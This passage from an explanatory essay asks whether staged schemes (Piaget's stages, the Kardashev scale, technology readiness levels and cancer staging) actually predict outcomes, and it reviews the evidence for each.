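The dispute over babies is harder to settle. Piaget noticed that babies under about eight months don't search for a toy after someone covers it with a cloth, and inferred that for them it no longer exists. In studies published in 1985 and 1987, Renée Baillargeon and her colleagues measured looking instead of reaching. Babies watched a screen swing backward like a drawbridge toward a box, hiding the box as it rose. Sometimes the screen stopped where the box should have blocked it. At other times it swung all the way down, because an experimenter had secretly removed the box. Babies of about five months, and some as young as three and a half months, looked longer at this impossible event. They showed no such preference when no box was in the way. Baillargeon concluded that they knew the hidden box was still there.

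Critics thought the babies might simply like to watch more movement. In 1999 Rivera and colleagues showed babies of about five months the screen without any box. The babies still looked longer at the full swing, contrary to Baillargeon's control result. Baillargeon could point to many other experiments that used no drawbridge. Even if she is right, babies who expect a hidden object to block a screen don't reach for one under a cloth until several months later. This makes it hard to name a single age at which babies acquire the idea of a permanent object, and acquiring it is a large part of Piaget's first stage.

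### Several ways of thinking at once

Robert Siegler, an American psychologist, thought the trouble came from asking which way of thinking a child has, when children usually have several. A six-year-old adding 2 and 7 may guess, count up from one, count on from seven, or remember the answer, and she may use a different method for the same sum the next day. In Siegler's *overlapping waves* model, set out in 1996, a child uses a mixture of methods at any given time, and each method becomes more common and then less common as better ones spread.

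An average can completely hide a mixture of methods. In a 1987 study, Siegler timed children's additions, and the average times suggested that they consistently counted on from the larger number. But when he asked them after each problem how they had solved it, they reported using that method only 36 percent of the time. He later found the same variety in number conservation. Five-year-olds would judge one pair of rows by length, count the next pair, and explain their answer for a third by saying that nobody had added anything.

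Siegler's account keeps some of Piaget's sequence, since counting from one generally peaks before counting on. It also explains why a slightly different procedure can have such a large effect. If a child already uses both good and bad methods, a small hint may change which one she picks.

### What the stages predict about school

In the mid-1970s, Michael Shayer and his colleagues in London gave written and demonstrated versions of Piaget's tasks to 14,000 British schoolchildren, according to the blog post *children are less able than they used to be* (2017). According to Piaget's age ranges, most pupils should have entered the formal stage in early secondary school, but in Shayer's results, pupils aged 11 were on average only about halfway through the concrete one. In a follow-up with 1,200 pupils aged 15 and 16, only about 30 percent had reached even early formal thinking, and the share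 did not increase after age 15.

Piaget had studied mostly children from good schools in Geneva. In 1972 he suggested that nearly everyone reaches formal thinking by 20, but perhaps only in their own line of work, so a mechanic might reason formally about engines but not about pendulums. This is plausible, but it makes the forecast much harder to test, because a researcher who finds no formal thinking in a 20-year-old may have tested them on the wrong topic.

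In 2007, Shayer, Denise Ginsburg and Robert Coe returned to one of the original tests, on volume and heaviness. They had scores for 10,023 pupils aged 11 and 12 from 2000 to 2003, and used a separate ability test to adjust for differences between schools. Boys' scores had fallen by 1.04 standard deviations since 1976, and girls' by 0.55. If scores follow a normal curve, the average boy in 2003 was level with a boy at about the 15th percentile in 1976. Yet children's scores on ordinary intelligence tests had been rising over much of the twentieth century. *IQ decline and Piaget* (Flynn and Shayer, 2018) reported that very high scores had become much rarer on three Piagetian tests in Britain, and that overall scores had fallen on one of them. In France, however, Flieller had found in 1999 that pupils were doing better on Piagetian tests than in earlier decades. Shayer favored the explanation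 that British children had spent less time playing with water, sand and other materials, which is simpler and easier to believe than so large a decline in their reasoning as a whole. If so, the test measures experience with such materials as well as a general level of thought.

Shayer and Philip Adey also tried to move pupils up a stage. For two years, their programme, Cognitive Acceleration through Science Education (CASE), replaced one science lesson every two weeks with a problem slightly too hard for the pupils' current way of thinking. *Accelerating the development of formal thinking in middle and high school* (Shayer and Adey, 1992) compared national exam results two years after the lessons ended. The boys had 40 percent more science grades of C or above than comparable boys outside the programme. Both sexes also did better in English, with an effect about half as large. Later results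 looked even stronger, with Tes' *cognitive course boosts exam results* reporting gains among 800 pupils in five schools equivalent to raising the share with a C or better in science from 43.7 to 62.5 percent.

If science lessons improved English grades, that would be good evidence for a general level of thinking, but Adey's *Cognitive acceleration* mentions two other explanations people offered: the lessons might have made pupils more confident, or the discussion might have improved their language directly. Adey proposed running a similar programme in history to test whether it raised science results. The original gains were also very uneven. About 40 percent of the boys and 25 percent of the girls improved by two standard deviations, while the rest did not differ from the controls. Reaching a new stage could produce this split, but so could lessons that only some teachers taught well.

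In a later and much larger trial, *Let's Think Secondary Science* (2016), an independent team of Hanley, Böhnke and colleagues randomly assigned 53 schools with over 8,000 pupils to an adapted version of CASE or to normal teaching. The effect on science scores was −0.02 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.04. The adapted version had 19 lessons instead of 30, a quarter of the teachers had taught six or fewer of them when surveyed, and 26 percent of pupils missed at least one test. The trial doesn't refute the claim of a delayed benefit, because it measured results right after the programme, when the original study had found no gain in science either. Hanley and colleagues also show that the earlier evidence was thin. That evidence came from 24 classes, and the analysis left out two schools that had dropped out or failed to teach the programme.

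Even if Piagetian tasks predict exam results, an ordinary intelligence test might serve a school just as well. In 1979 Lloyd Humphreys and Charles Parsons reanalyzed the scores of young people who had taken both kinds of test. The researchers who collected the data had concluded that the two kinds measured different things. Humphreys and Parsons found that they shared a large *general factor*, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation across many tests. They concluded that Piagetian tasks are in effect another way to measure intelligence. The overlap is probably smaller in an ordinary classroom, because the sample covered a wide range of ages and included people with intellectual disabilities, which makes almost any two mental tests correlate more strongly.

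This result is consistent with the low correlations between single tasks. If thirty tasks correlate with one another at only 0.25 on average, the total score will still correlate at about 0.91 with the total on thirty more tasks of the same kind. A long battery can therefore rank children reliably even though passing one task only weakly predicts passing another. But ranking children doesn't require stages, and a teacher can't tell from the ranking which tasks a particular child can do.

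### Levels for each subject

From the 1970s onward, several psychologists, known as neo-Piagetians, tried to repair the theory by giving up the idea that a child is at one stage in every domain. They kept ordered levels but applied them within a single domain, such as number, space or social understanding.

Robbie Case, a Canadian psychologist, argued that working memory grows through childhood and limits how complex a child's thinking can be at a given age, but that what she develops within this limit depends on experience. She might understand numbers well and stories poorly. If Case was right, practice with basic number ideas should help with other numerical problems. Case and Sharon Griffin tested this prediction with kindergarten children from poor families, who played games based on counting and the number line. The children also improved at telling the time, handling money and judging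 which side of a balance would go down, which the games had not covered.

Kurt Fischer, an American psychologist, added that even within a domain a child doesn't have a single level. She may tell a complex story just after an adult has shown her how, and a much simpler one a few minutes later on her own. Fischer therefore described each child's ability as a range, from what she does unaided to the best she can do with support. He found that sudden, stage-like jumps appeared mainly at the top of this range, while everyday performance rose slowly and unevenly. This helps explain some of the disputes over procedure, because researchers who give children more help will find higher levels.

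Michael Commons and his colleagues went further and assigned levels to tasks instead of people. In their *model of hierarchical complexity*, a task belongs to the next order up if it requires coordinating at least two actions of the order below in a non-arbitrary way. For example, working out 7 × (3 + 5) as 7 × 3 plus 7 × 5 coordinates adding with multiplying, so it is a higher-order task than either. Researchers can therefore grade a task before anyone attempts it. The order among tasks is true by definition, as in Brainerd's measurement sequences. How well the grades predict difficulty is still an open question, though Commons and his colleagues report strong correlations. A long sum can be harder than a short problem of a higher order, so a fair test has to compare tasks of similar length and familiarity.

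With these repairs, someone who knows where a child stands in arithmetic can still make a reasonable guess about what she will learn next in it, and can expect some transfer to closely related problems. But the repairs give up the inference that made Piaget's stages so attractive to teachers, that a child's answers about a few tokens on a table show how she thinks about everything else. A school would have to assess each domain separately and know in advance where each one ends. If researchers draw those boundaries only after seeing which skills transferred, they can explain away any failure to transfer by saying that the skills belong to different domains.

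## Levels on one physical quantity: the Kardashev scale

Piaget's stages ran into trouble because each covered many abilities that turned out to develop separately. The Kardashev scale avoids this problem by ranking civilizations on a single number, the power they use in watts. Its levels therefore measure a common quantity by definition, so we can ask how much a well-measured quantity helps with forecasting.

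### Which signals a radio search could detect

The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev introduced the scale in a five-page paper of 1964, "Transmission of Information by Extraterrestrial Civilizations." As Space.com's article *The Kardashev scale* explains, most of the paper calculates how powerful a signal would have to be for radio astronomers of the time to detect it. Centauri Dreams' *What Kardashev Really Said* (2014) quotes his three definitions:

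| Type | Description | Power (watts) |
|---|---|---|
| I | Close to the technological level of Earth in 1964 | 4 × 10¹² |
| II | Able to harness the energy of its own star | 4 × 10²⁶ |
| III | In possession of energy on the scale of its own galaxy | 4 × 10³⁷ |

A transmitter that broadcasts in all directions needs four times the power to reach twice as far. By a later estimate, a broadcast that a 100-meter radio telescope could pick up from 1,000 light-years away would take about 10¹⁵ watts. That is 250 times the power humanity used in 1964, but less than a hundred-billionth of what a Type II civilization has. A narrow beam takes far less power, but the senders would have to aim it at us. So it made sense to sort possible targets by power. Ćirković (2016) describes the scale as a practical way to classify them by their effect on their surroundings. This use of the scale doesn't depend on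 whether any civilization ever moves from one type to the next.

### Humanity at 0.73

In 1973 the American astronomer Carl Sagan suggested adding decimals. He also moved Type I up to 10¹⁶ watts, which implied 10²⁶ for Type II and 10³⁶ for Type III. Later writers turned his examples into a formula that usually carries his name:

K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10

Here P is power in watts. Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, and the logarithm of that is 13.3. Subtracting 6 and dividing by 10 gives K ≈ 0.73.

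Each tenth of a point on the scale is a tenfold increase in power, so at 0.73 we have about 0.2 percent of the power that Type I requires, not 73 percent. The steps are still equal in the sense that the same difference in K always means the same ratio of power. This makes averaging or extrapolating K easier to justify than doing the same with language levels.

### Dates from a growth rate

Kardashev realized that the power of a whole star might seem absurdly large, so he calculated how long it would take to reach if power use grew by 1 percent a year. Going from Type I to Type II on his original scale means multiplying power by 10¹⁴. The number of years is

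ln(10¹⁴) / ln(1.01) = 32.24 / 0.00995 ≈ 3,240

Type III requires a factor of 10²⁵, which takes about 5,790 years. Kardashev rounded these figures to 3,200 and 5,800. They depend heavily on the growth rate:

| Annual growth | Years to Type II | Years to Type III |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 6,460 | 11,540 |
| 1% | 3,240 | 5,790 |
| 2% | 1,630 | 2,910 |

World energy use has never settled at one rate for long. It was about 0.64 trillion watts in 1800, 1.4 trillion in 1900, 4.9 trillion in 1965, 13 trillion in 2000 and 17 trillion in 2015. That works out to yearly growth of roughly 0.8 percent in the nineteenth century, 1.9 percent from 1900 to 1965, 2.8 percent from then until 2000, and 1.8 percent over the next fifteen years. (The figures before and after 1965 come from different data series, so the second rate is especially rough.)

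We can treat Kardashev's 1 percent annual growth as a forecast, although he probably meant it only as a modest illustration. Starting from 4.9 trillion watts in 1965, it gives about 8 trillion in 2015, less than half the actual 17 trillion. Continuing the trend from 1900 to 1965 would have given about 13 trillion, which is closer. An error of a factor of two looks tiny on the Kardashev scale, where 8 trillion watts is K = 0.69 and 17 trillion is 0.72.

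Over longer periods, constant growth runs into physical limits. If power use grew 1 percent a year from today's level, in about 900 years humanity would be using as much power as Earth receives from the sun. Waste heat would be a serious problem well before then, so further growth would probably have to happen off the planet. The date for Type III is even harder to believe. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light-years across, so even at the speed of light, people from Earth could not reach most of its stars in 5,800 years. To reach Type III by then, they would need some other source of energy as large as a galaxy's starlight.

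### When will we reach Type I?

Modern forecasters have mostly focused on Type I. In 2008 the physicist Michio Kaku assumed growth of about 3 percent a year and expected humanity to reach Type I in 100 to 200 years. *Avoiding the Great Filter* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2022) used a more detailed model and estimated the date as 2371.

They started from a world energy supply of 1.90 × 10¹³ watts in 2018, or K = 0.728. To reflect climate policy, they assumed that fossil fuel use would peak in 2030 and fall to 1 percent of that peak by 2050. They assumed renewable energy would grow 2.17 percent a year, its average since 1971, and nuclear power 2.47 percent, based on an optimistic projection by the International Energy Agency. Nuclear power grew an average of 7.53 percent a year from 1971 to 2018 but only 0.55 percent from 1998 to 2017, so past data could have justified very different rates.

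The model is detailed for the next thirty years, but its date depends mainly on the three centuries after that, when it simply has both sources keep growing. Jiang and colleagues call an earlier forecast of 2347 overly simplified because it used simple exponential growth, but their own date, 2371, is only 24 years later. To reach it, total energy supply would have to grow by an average of about 1.8 percent a year for 353 years. If the average were 1 percent, the date would move to about 2650. They do say that their assumptions are idealized and that 2371 may be too early.

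A newer forecast from the same lead author is much less credible. *From Earthbound to Stars* (Jiang and Das, 2025) predicts Type I in about 2271, using a threshold of 2.03 × 10¹⁷ watts and nuclear growth of 1.57 percent. With the same growth rate, its results show power reaching the much lower threshold of 10¹⁶ watts in about 2635, which is impossible because a growing power supply has to pass the lower threshold first. Jiang and Das also suggest that Type II might come between 3200 and 3500, but acknowledge that they have no comprehensive theoretical foundation for projecting it.

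Better arithmetic would fix the impossible dates, but it wouldn't tell us how fast civilizations grow. A doctor can weigh a child precisely, but she needs records of how other children grew to predict the child's weight at ten. Kardashev's scale lets us measure a civilization's energy use, but we have no comparable growth records because we know of only one civilization, and it hasn't reached Type I. We may likewise be able to measure any other well-defined quantity, including the computing power used to train an AI system, without being able to predict its growth.

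The order of the scale's levels is also no help in predicting whether growth will continue, stop or reverse, because it holds as trivially as the order of height bands. Evidence about that would have to come from other civilizations. In *Strategies of Searching for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, Kardashev (1980) hoped that finding one would offer "a guideline to the possible development of our civilization."

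### Searching galaxies for waste heat

The scale has been more useful for deciding what to look for. In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that an advanced civilization might surround its star with structures that absorb its light, now called a Dyson sphere. Whatever the builders did with the energy, most of it would eventually leave as heat, which telescopes could detect as an infrared glow even if the builders sent no signals.

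The largest search for Type III civilizations is G-HAT ("Glimpsing Heat from Alien Technology"). Griffith, Wright and colleagues (2015), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, used data from WISE, a satellite that had mapped the whole sky in infrared. About 100,000 galaxies appeared large enough in the sky to be included. The only earlier search of this kind in a peer-reviewed journal had covered 163 galaxies.

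Dust also absorbs starlight and glows in the infrared, so a galaxy that is forming many stars can look like an inhabited one. Griffith and colleagues therefore modeled each galaxy as if it had no dust. This attributes all of the extra infrared light to aliens, so it gives a cautious upper limit on their waste heat. No galaxy appeared to be converting more than 85 percent of its starlight into waste heat. Fifty were consistent with more than 50 percent, and the researchers presumed all fifty were natural.

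The 85 percent limit doesn't rule out every civilization that would count as Type III on Sagan's version of the scale. One that used a tenth of the starlight in a galaxy like the Milky Way would have a K slightly above 3 but fall below the limit. The survey could also miss a civilization that released its energy in some form other than infrared light.

### Seven candidate stars

Project Hephaistos, based at Uppsala University in Sweden, looks for Dyson spheres around individual stars. In *Project Hephaistos* (2024), Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues started with about five million stars within 300 parsecs (roughly 1,000 light-years). About 320,000 had usable detections at the two infrared wavelengths where a Dyson sphere should stand out. The team compared these stars' brightness at different wavelengths with 220,745 simulated combinations of a star and a partial Dyson sphere, and kept about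 11,000 that matched well enough. A neural network then removed stars in dusty nebulae, and further checks removed weak signals and blurred images, leaving seven candidates, labeled A to G.

All seven are M dwarfs, which are small, dim stars. In the best-fitting model for candidate D, a sphere catches about 16 percent of the star's light, which would be at most about 2 × 10²⁴ watts, or K ≈ 1.8. Even a complete sphere around such a star would reach only about 1.9, although its builders would be using all of their star's energy, as Kardashev's description of Type II requires. Centauri Dreams points out that Type II can mean either using a star's energy or using a comparable amount.

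A simpler explanation for the candidates appeared within weeks. Ren, Garrett and Siemion (2024), in *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates*, found radio sources very close to A, B and G on the sky. M dwarfs rarely give off steady radio waves, but galaxies with an active black hole at the center often do. If such a galaxy is also full of hot dust, it is bright in the infrared and very faint in visible light. WISE images are too blurred to separate it from a star a few arcseconds away (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree).

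Ren and colleagues thought these galaxies could account for all seven candidates. The galaxies are rare, about one in every 31 square degrees of sky, but five million stars give many chances for an accidental alignment. Circles with a radius of 10 arcseconds around each star would together cover about 120 square degrees and should contain about four such galaxies. Other kinds of dusty galaxy would add to that number.

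Later observations have mostly supported this explanation. *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (Ren, Garrett and colleagues, 2026) reports that sharper radio images confirmed a background galaxy near G. It also reports strong evidence of contamination for B and C and suggestive evidence for A, but no obvious sign for D, E or F. Observations with the James Webb Space Telescope then showed that D and E were contaminated too. *Project Hephaistos* (Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues, 2026) attributes the extra infrared light in each case to a galaxy about one arcsecond from the star. A Dyson sphere would have been too close to its star for the telescope to separate the two.

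Of the original seven candidates, only F still has no sign of a background galaxy. D and E also seemed to have none until the Webb images. *Project Hephaistos* (Korn, Suazo and colleagues, 2026) adds three candidates that originally failed the signal-strength test, and the evidence on those is still weak or missing.

### What finding nothing can rule out

If G-HAT would have caught every galaxy above its 85 percent limit, finding none in 100,000 means, with 95 percent confidence, that fewer than about 3 in 100,000 galaxies exceed that limit. Suazo and colleagues cite an earlier study of more than 100 million stars, which found that at most about 1 in 100,000 could have a Dyson sphere of the most easily detected kind.

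These results tell us much less about how civilizations develop. Suppose that a fraction *f* of galaxies contain a civilization old enough to have spread, and that a fraction *g* of those civilizations end up using most of their galaxy's starlight. G-HAT limits only the product *f* × *g*. If every galaxy had an old civilization, the result would mean that almost none of them become Type III. But if only one galaxy in a million has one, every such civilization could become Type III and a survey of 100,000 galaxies would still probably find nothing.

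The astronomer Michael Hart argued in 1975 that a spacefaring species would fill its galaxy in a short time compared with the galaxy's age. If he was right, most galaxies should be either full or empty, and the survey suggests that they are empty. *Observational Constraints on the Great Filter* (2020) discusses the possibility that life or civilization hardly ever gets started, and the possibility that something stops civilizations after they reach our level. Only the second would count against the idea that civilizations keep climbing, and we can't tell from an empty sky which is true.

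### Advancing without using more energy

A civilization might also stop climbing because it no longer needs to. The astrophysicist Brian Koberlein, commenting on the 2371 forecast in *just our type*, calls the scale a very blunt tool and points out that low-power computing and greater efficiency can let technology advance while energy use stays flat or falls. For example, a country that replaces its old light bulbs with LEDs can get the same light from a fraction of the power, and its K falls slightly. The anthropologist Leslie White allowed for this in 1943, when he proposed that culture advances as people harness more energy per head or use it more efficiently, but Kardashev's scale measures only total energy use.

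So far total energy use has kept rising despite gains in efficiency, because people have found new uses for energy faster than they have saved it on old ones. There may also be a limit to the savings. Jiang and Das cite Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Once conventional computers got close to that minimum, more computing at the same temperature would again take more energy. Growth in energy use could then resume if people kept wanting more computation, but whether they would depends on what they value, and we can't infer that from the number of watts they use today.

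## Levels used to make decisions: technology readiness levels

Unlike the Kardashev scale, which also came out of space research, technology readiness levels help governments decide whether to spend billions on a new satellite or aircraft. Officials who use them this way rely on the consequence claim, because they expect a technology's level to predict whether a project will stay on schedule and within budget.

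Stan Sadin of NASA devised the first version of the scale in the 1970s, and his colleague John Mankins published the standard nine-level definitions in 1995. The US Department of Defense adopted it in the early 2000s on the advice of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. The European Union has used it in research funding since 2014. According to ERA-LEARN's *EC Report on Technology Readiness Levels (TRL) to analyse Technology Progression*, most projects in Horizon Europe, the EU's research program, start at levels 1 to 3, and almost half reach levels 6 to 8 by the end.

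### Nine levels and a gate

| Level | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | Researchers have observed the basic principles |
| 2 | Someone has proposed an application |
| 3 | Analysis and experiments support the key idea |
| 4 | Components work in a laboratory |
| 5 | Components work in realistic conditions |
| 6 | A prototype works in realistic conditions |
| 7 | A prototype works in the setting where people will use it |
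| 8 | The finished system has passed its tests |
| 9 | The finished system has worked in actual use |

GAO's *Best Practices* (1999) gives the example of an aircraft radio. At level 5, engineers have attached its parts to plywood and wired them together by hand. At level 7, they have put the radio in a realistic case and tried it on a substitute aircraft. It reaches level 9 after working on several missions in its intended aircraft.

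To assess a project, reviewers list the new technologies it needs and compare each one's test results with the level definitions. *Technology Readiness Levels (TRL)*, a guide from the Swiss research ministry (SBFI), notes that a rating applies only to a specific system, use and environment. The order of the levels holds largely by definition, since nobody can test a finished radio before building one. In *An Analysis of TRL-Based Cost and Schedule Models*, Kenley and El-Khoury (2012) call the assumption that the levels come in order trivial.

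Officials use the levels to make decisions by setting a gate, a minimum level for moving to the next phase. In 1999 the Air Force's research laboratory considered level 6 an acceptable risk for launching a weapon program and level 7 for starting full engineering development. If a technology falls short, managers can wait, use an older technology, or go ahead anyway. Hughes delayed its HS-702 satellite until new solar cells were ready, which took over ten years. The Navy kept an existing weapon ejection system for its Virginia-class submarine when the new one failed to mature. The Army went ahead with the Comanche helicopter although its avionics and night-vision sensor were only at level 3, because the helicopter could not meet its performance requirements without them.

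### Overruns in programs that started early

GAO's 1999 study covered 23 technologies from six companies and five weapon programs. The Comanche helicopter's development cost grew by 101 percent and its schedule by 120 percent. An anti-tank weapon whose key technologies had started at levels 2 and 3 went 88 percent over its planned cost and 62 percent over its schedule. The HS-702 satellite, whose solar cells were at level 6 when the program started, had no overruns, and neither did a Jaguar car whose new controls had reached level 8.

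The differences are large, but these are only four products. GAO picked the companies because they were known for developing advanced products quickly, and managers rated their technologies in hindsight. GAO also said Comanche had many other problems, including changes in its funding.

Two of the more promising cases later turned out badly. The first HS-702 satellites, launched from late 1999, lost power as the reflectors beside their solar cells clouded over. An amphibious vehicle for the Marines had several key technologies at level 6 and was still within 15 percent of its estimates in 1999. In 2011, after years of breakdowns and rising costs, the Pentagon announced that it was canceling the vehicle.

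GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2006) draws a broader comparison from a review of 52 weapon systems. Development costs had grown by an average of 34.9 percent in programs that started with immature technology and 4.8 percent in those that started with mature technology. These are simple averages, not adjusted for how ambitious the programs were. GAO's full advice, which also sets standards for design and production, was harder to test because hardly any programs followed it. GAO (2008) found that none of 72 programs had met all of its standards at the right times.

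The best-known study of readiness levels and schedules is Dubos, Saleh and Braun's *Technology Readiness Level, Schedule Risk and Slippage in Spacecraft Design* (2007), which uses data from 28 NASA programs. On average, programs that started at level 4 took 78 percent longer than planned. The overrun was 57 percent at level 5, 20 percent at level 6, 19 percent at level 7 and 7 percent at level 8.

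Dubos and colleagues fitted a curve to these figures and reported an R² of 0.94, meaning that the curve accounts for 94 percent of the variation. But the figures are five averages, which hide the differences between programs at the same level. At every level, at least one program finished almost on time. The risk specialist Edmund Conrow challenged the analysis in *Technology Readiness Levels and Space Program Schedule Change* (2011). *An Assumptions-Based Framework for TRL-Based Cost and Schedule Models* (El-Khoury and Kenley, 2014) reports that Conrow's own regression on the underlying NASA data gave an R² of only 0.26. That would still be useful for setting aside extra time for a group of projects, but it is much too low to predict how late any one of them will be.

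Near-perfect fits have misled other researchers too. Katz, Sarkani and Mazzuchi (2012), in *Empirical Assessment Of Technology and Design Parameters on the Schedule and Cost*, grouped 32 weapon systems by the maturity of their technology and fitted the same kind of curve. Their preliminary results had an R² of 0.988 for delays and 0.991 for growth in unit cost, both measured up to the design review. Katz, Sarkani and colleagues (2015) later concluded, in *The Relationship of Technology and Design Maturity to DoD Weapon System Cost*, that following GAO's guidance on technology maturity affected only the schedule, while following its guidance on design maturity, which is based on the share of engineering drawings ready for release, affected both schedule and cost. Katz's dissertation also reports no good evidence that the Pentagon's own maturity guidance affected either.

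The evidence that low readiness predicts delays is fairly consistent but imprecise, while the evidence on cost is contradictory. GAO's averages differ by a factor of seven, but a few programs with very large overruns could produce much of that gap.

### Waiting, ambition and the starting date

Even if programs launched at lower readiness levels were reliably more delayed, that wouldn't show that requiring a minimum level before launch prevents delays. Suppose one team launches a program at level 4, promises to deliver in five years and takes nine. Another team spends four years in the laboratory, launches at level 7, promises five years and takes five. The first program overruns its schedule by 80 percent and the second finishes on time, but both teams deliver nine years after they began. Ford spent more than ten years developing its voice controls before it put them in the Jaguar, and none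 of that time counted as part of the car's schedule.

Waiting may still save money, because a few researchers in a laboratory cost much less than a large engineering team that can't proceed. GAO cites industry experts who estimate that a problem costs ten times as much to fix once product development has begun. If that were typical, though, Katz and colleagues should have found an effect on cost.

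The programs also differ in other ways. Managers who choose proven technology often have less demanding requirements, and organizations that are able to wait may be better run. Ford's Jaguar team turned down a night-vision system at level 8 because it cost too much. A company with that kind of discipline would probably have fewer overruns even without using readiness levels.

To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare equally ambitious programs that started at different levels for an unrelated reason, such as the date a budget passed. GAO's comparisons and the NASA study don't do this. They support using a low level as a warning sign, but an official can't use them to estimate how much of the delay she would avoid by holding the program back.

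### How hard the next step will be

A readiness level describes what engineers have already achieved. A technology at level 6 may still need years of expensive work, while one at level 2 may be easy to finish. Researchers have proposed separate scales for the difficulty of the remaining work. Conrow recommended never using readiness levels alone to assess risk.

El-Khoury and Kenley tested how well the levels forecast development times for 19 NASA aviation technologies. Technologies that moved quickly through one early step tended to move quickly through the next, up to level 5. After that the pattern disappeared, perhaps because after level 6 a technology leaves the research laboratory and another team builds it into a working system. Kenley and El-Khoury had earlier found that the step from level 6 to level 7 was the most variable. Officials who set a gate at level 6 therefore approve projects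 just before their least predictable step.

The simplest forecast is that every technology will take the median time for each step. El-Khoury and Kenley also tried more elaborate methods, and the best of these, which also used the technology's own earlier progress, reduced the error by 15 percent. They weren't sure this gain would hold up with more data, and advised using the median for now. All 19 technologies had reached at least level 6, so we can't use the data to estimate how often projects fail before then. An Army dataset covers 582 technologies, but it contains planned dates rather than actual ones.

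The apparently strong support for a gate in El-Khoury and Kenley's data comes almost entirely from one technology, the tiltrotor, which lets an aircraft take off like a helicopter and fly like an airplane. The standard deviation of the time remaining until level 9 was above ten years at level 5 and only 5.6 years at level 6, but the tiltrotor took 22 years to get from level 5 to level 6. Without it, the standard deviation in their data is about 4.6 years at level 5 and 4.4 at level 6.

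### Ready parts in an unready system

Managers often want one number for a large system whose components are at different levels. Averaging the levels treats an ordinal scale as if its steps were equal, and it can hide the component that matters most. If nine components are at level 8 and one is at level 2, the average is 7.4, which would pass a gate at level 7 even if the immature component were the engine. Dubos and colleagues weighted components by cost and rounded the result down. This helps when the immature component is expensive, but a cheap one can delay a program just as badly. El-Khoury and Kenley suggest that the lowest level might be a better summary.

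Conrow tried to make the steps comparable by asking experts how much more mature each level was than the others. On his adjusted scale, level 9 stays at about 9 but level 6 falls to about 2.9, which puts a technology at level 6 only about a third of the way to completion. El-Khoury and Kenley doubt that such answers mean much, because one expert may be thinking of cost and another of remaining time.

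Other engineers have combined readiness levels with similar ratings for the connections between components to calculate a "system readiness level." Defense Acquisition University (2016) published a version by Sean Ross that also includes readiness for manufacturing. The systems engineer Edouard Kujawski had already criticized this approach in 2013 because it multiplies ordinal ratings. A component at level 3 with a connection at level 6 gives the same product, 18, as a component at level 6 with a connection at level 3, although the engineers would have different work to do.

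Connecting the components can be the hardest part of building a system. Comanche's designers wanted to replace separate radios and navigation equipment with modules that shared a processor. The contractor struggled to get the modules to work at the same time within the size and weight limits, and about ten years after the program began, the avionics had still not passed level 5.

A component can also drop to a lower readiness level when engineers move it to a new system. The first Ariane 5 rocket, in 1996, reused a guidance unit that was at level 9 for Ariane 4, where it had flown successfully. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster, which produced a number too large for the unit's software to handle, and the rocket broke up less than a minute after launch.

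People who work with the scale recognize these problems. In a 2020 study of practitioners, Alison Olechowski and colleagues identified fifteen recurring challenges, including connecting components, judging the effect of a new environment, and dealing with subjective ratings.

### Pressure at the gate

Subjective ratings are a bigger problem when money depends on them. GAO explained in 1999 that military research organizations seldom had the funds to take a technology beyond level 5, while weapon programs had much larger budgets. Researchers therefore often had to get an immature technology into a program to fund the rest of its development. A program manager who asked for another year of testing could lose the funding for the next phase. A strict gate gives these researchers and managers a reason to rate the technology generously. AI developers may have a similar incentive when they assess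 their own models against safety thresholds.

An Army program to replace the Stinger anti-aircraft missile may be a recent example of contractors rating their technology too high. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to struggle with key weapons development timelines* (2026), the program office did its own assessment and found some critical technologies less mature than the contractors, Raytheon and Lockheed Martin, had reported. Officials could not say definitively why, but thought the contractors might have interpreted the levels less strictly. GAO warns in its assessment guide, which ArgonDigital quotes, that contractors may be too optimistic "especially prior to contract award." We don't know how common this is, because outsiders can rarely check the ratings against the test results.

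Officials can also let immature technology through. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) examined a faster route for weapon programs, which should take no more than five years. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of 40 programs entered it with immature technologies, some below level 3, according to Army Times' *Pentagon's top new weapons programs are 12 years behind schedule* (2026). Seven of eight programs now on this route still have immature technologies. GAO recommended that the Pentagon require mature technology at the start or develop the immature parts separately. The Pentagon agreed, as it had generally agreed with similar advice in 1999.

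### Readiness levels for AI

Martínez-Plumed, Gómez and Hernández-Orallo (2021) applied the scale to AI in *Futures of Artificial Intelligence through Technology Readiness Levels*. They rated each technology at several degrees of generality, from one narrow task to a broad range of tasks, and concluded that narrow systems could reach high levels, but that these were "still out of reach for more general capabilities." They also used past changes in the ratings to help forecast short-term and mid-term trends.

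Their conclusion about general systems was soon out of date. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by 2026 people routinely used general-purpose models to write software, translate documents and answer questions on almost any subject. Such a model is at level 9 as a general assistant, because the finished system has worked in actual use. The narrow versions didn't have to mature first. Developers trained broad models on large amounts of text, and these models took over many tasks that had previously needed separate systems.

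The pattern has held up better for driving. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several American cities, but their operators still restrict where they can go, and no car that can drive itself anywhere is in use.

Even for language models, a level 9 rating for one use doesn't apply to others. A hospital that wanted a popular chatbot to recommend drug doses would need to assess it again for that purpose, and might find it several levels lower.

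## Stage schemes that did predict, and what they have in common

Readiness levels give officials only a rough warning of delay. Doctors make better predictions with a similar scheme, cancer staging, partly because they claim less for it and keep checking it against patients' outcomes.

A cancer's stage depends on how far the original tumor has grown (T), how many nearby lymph nodes it has reached (N), and whether it has spread to distant organs (M). The table shows some of the rules for colorectal cancer in the eighth edition of the American Joint Committee on Cancer's system, the current international standard. The survival figures come from *A Critical Examination of the Changes Proposed by the AJCCCCEP* (Pan, Kakavand and colleagues, 2026), a study of 4,257 patients who had surgery at a Sydney hospital between 2005 and 2024.

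| Stage | How far the tumor has grown | Lymph nodes reached | Alive after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | No further than the bowel's muscle layer (T1–T2) | None | 82.7% |
| IIA | Through the muscle (T3) | None | 76.0% |
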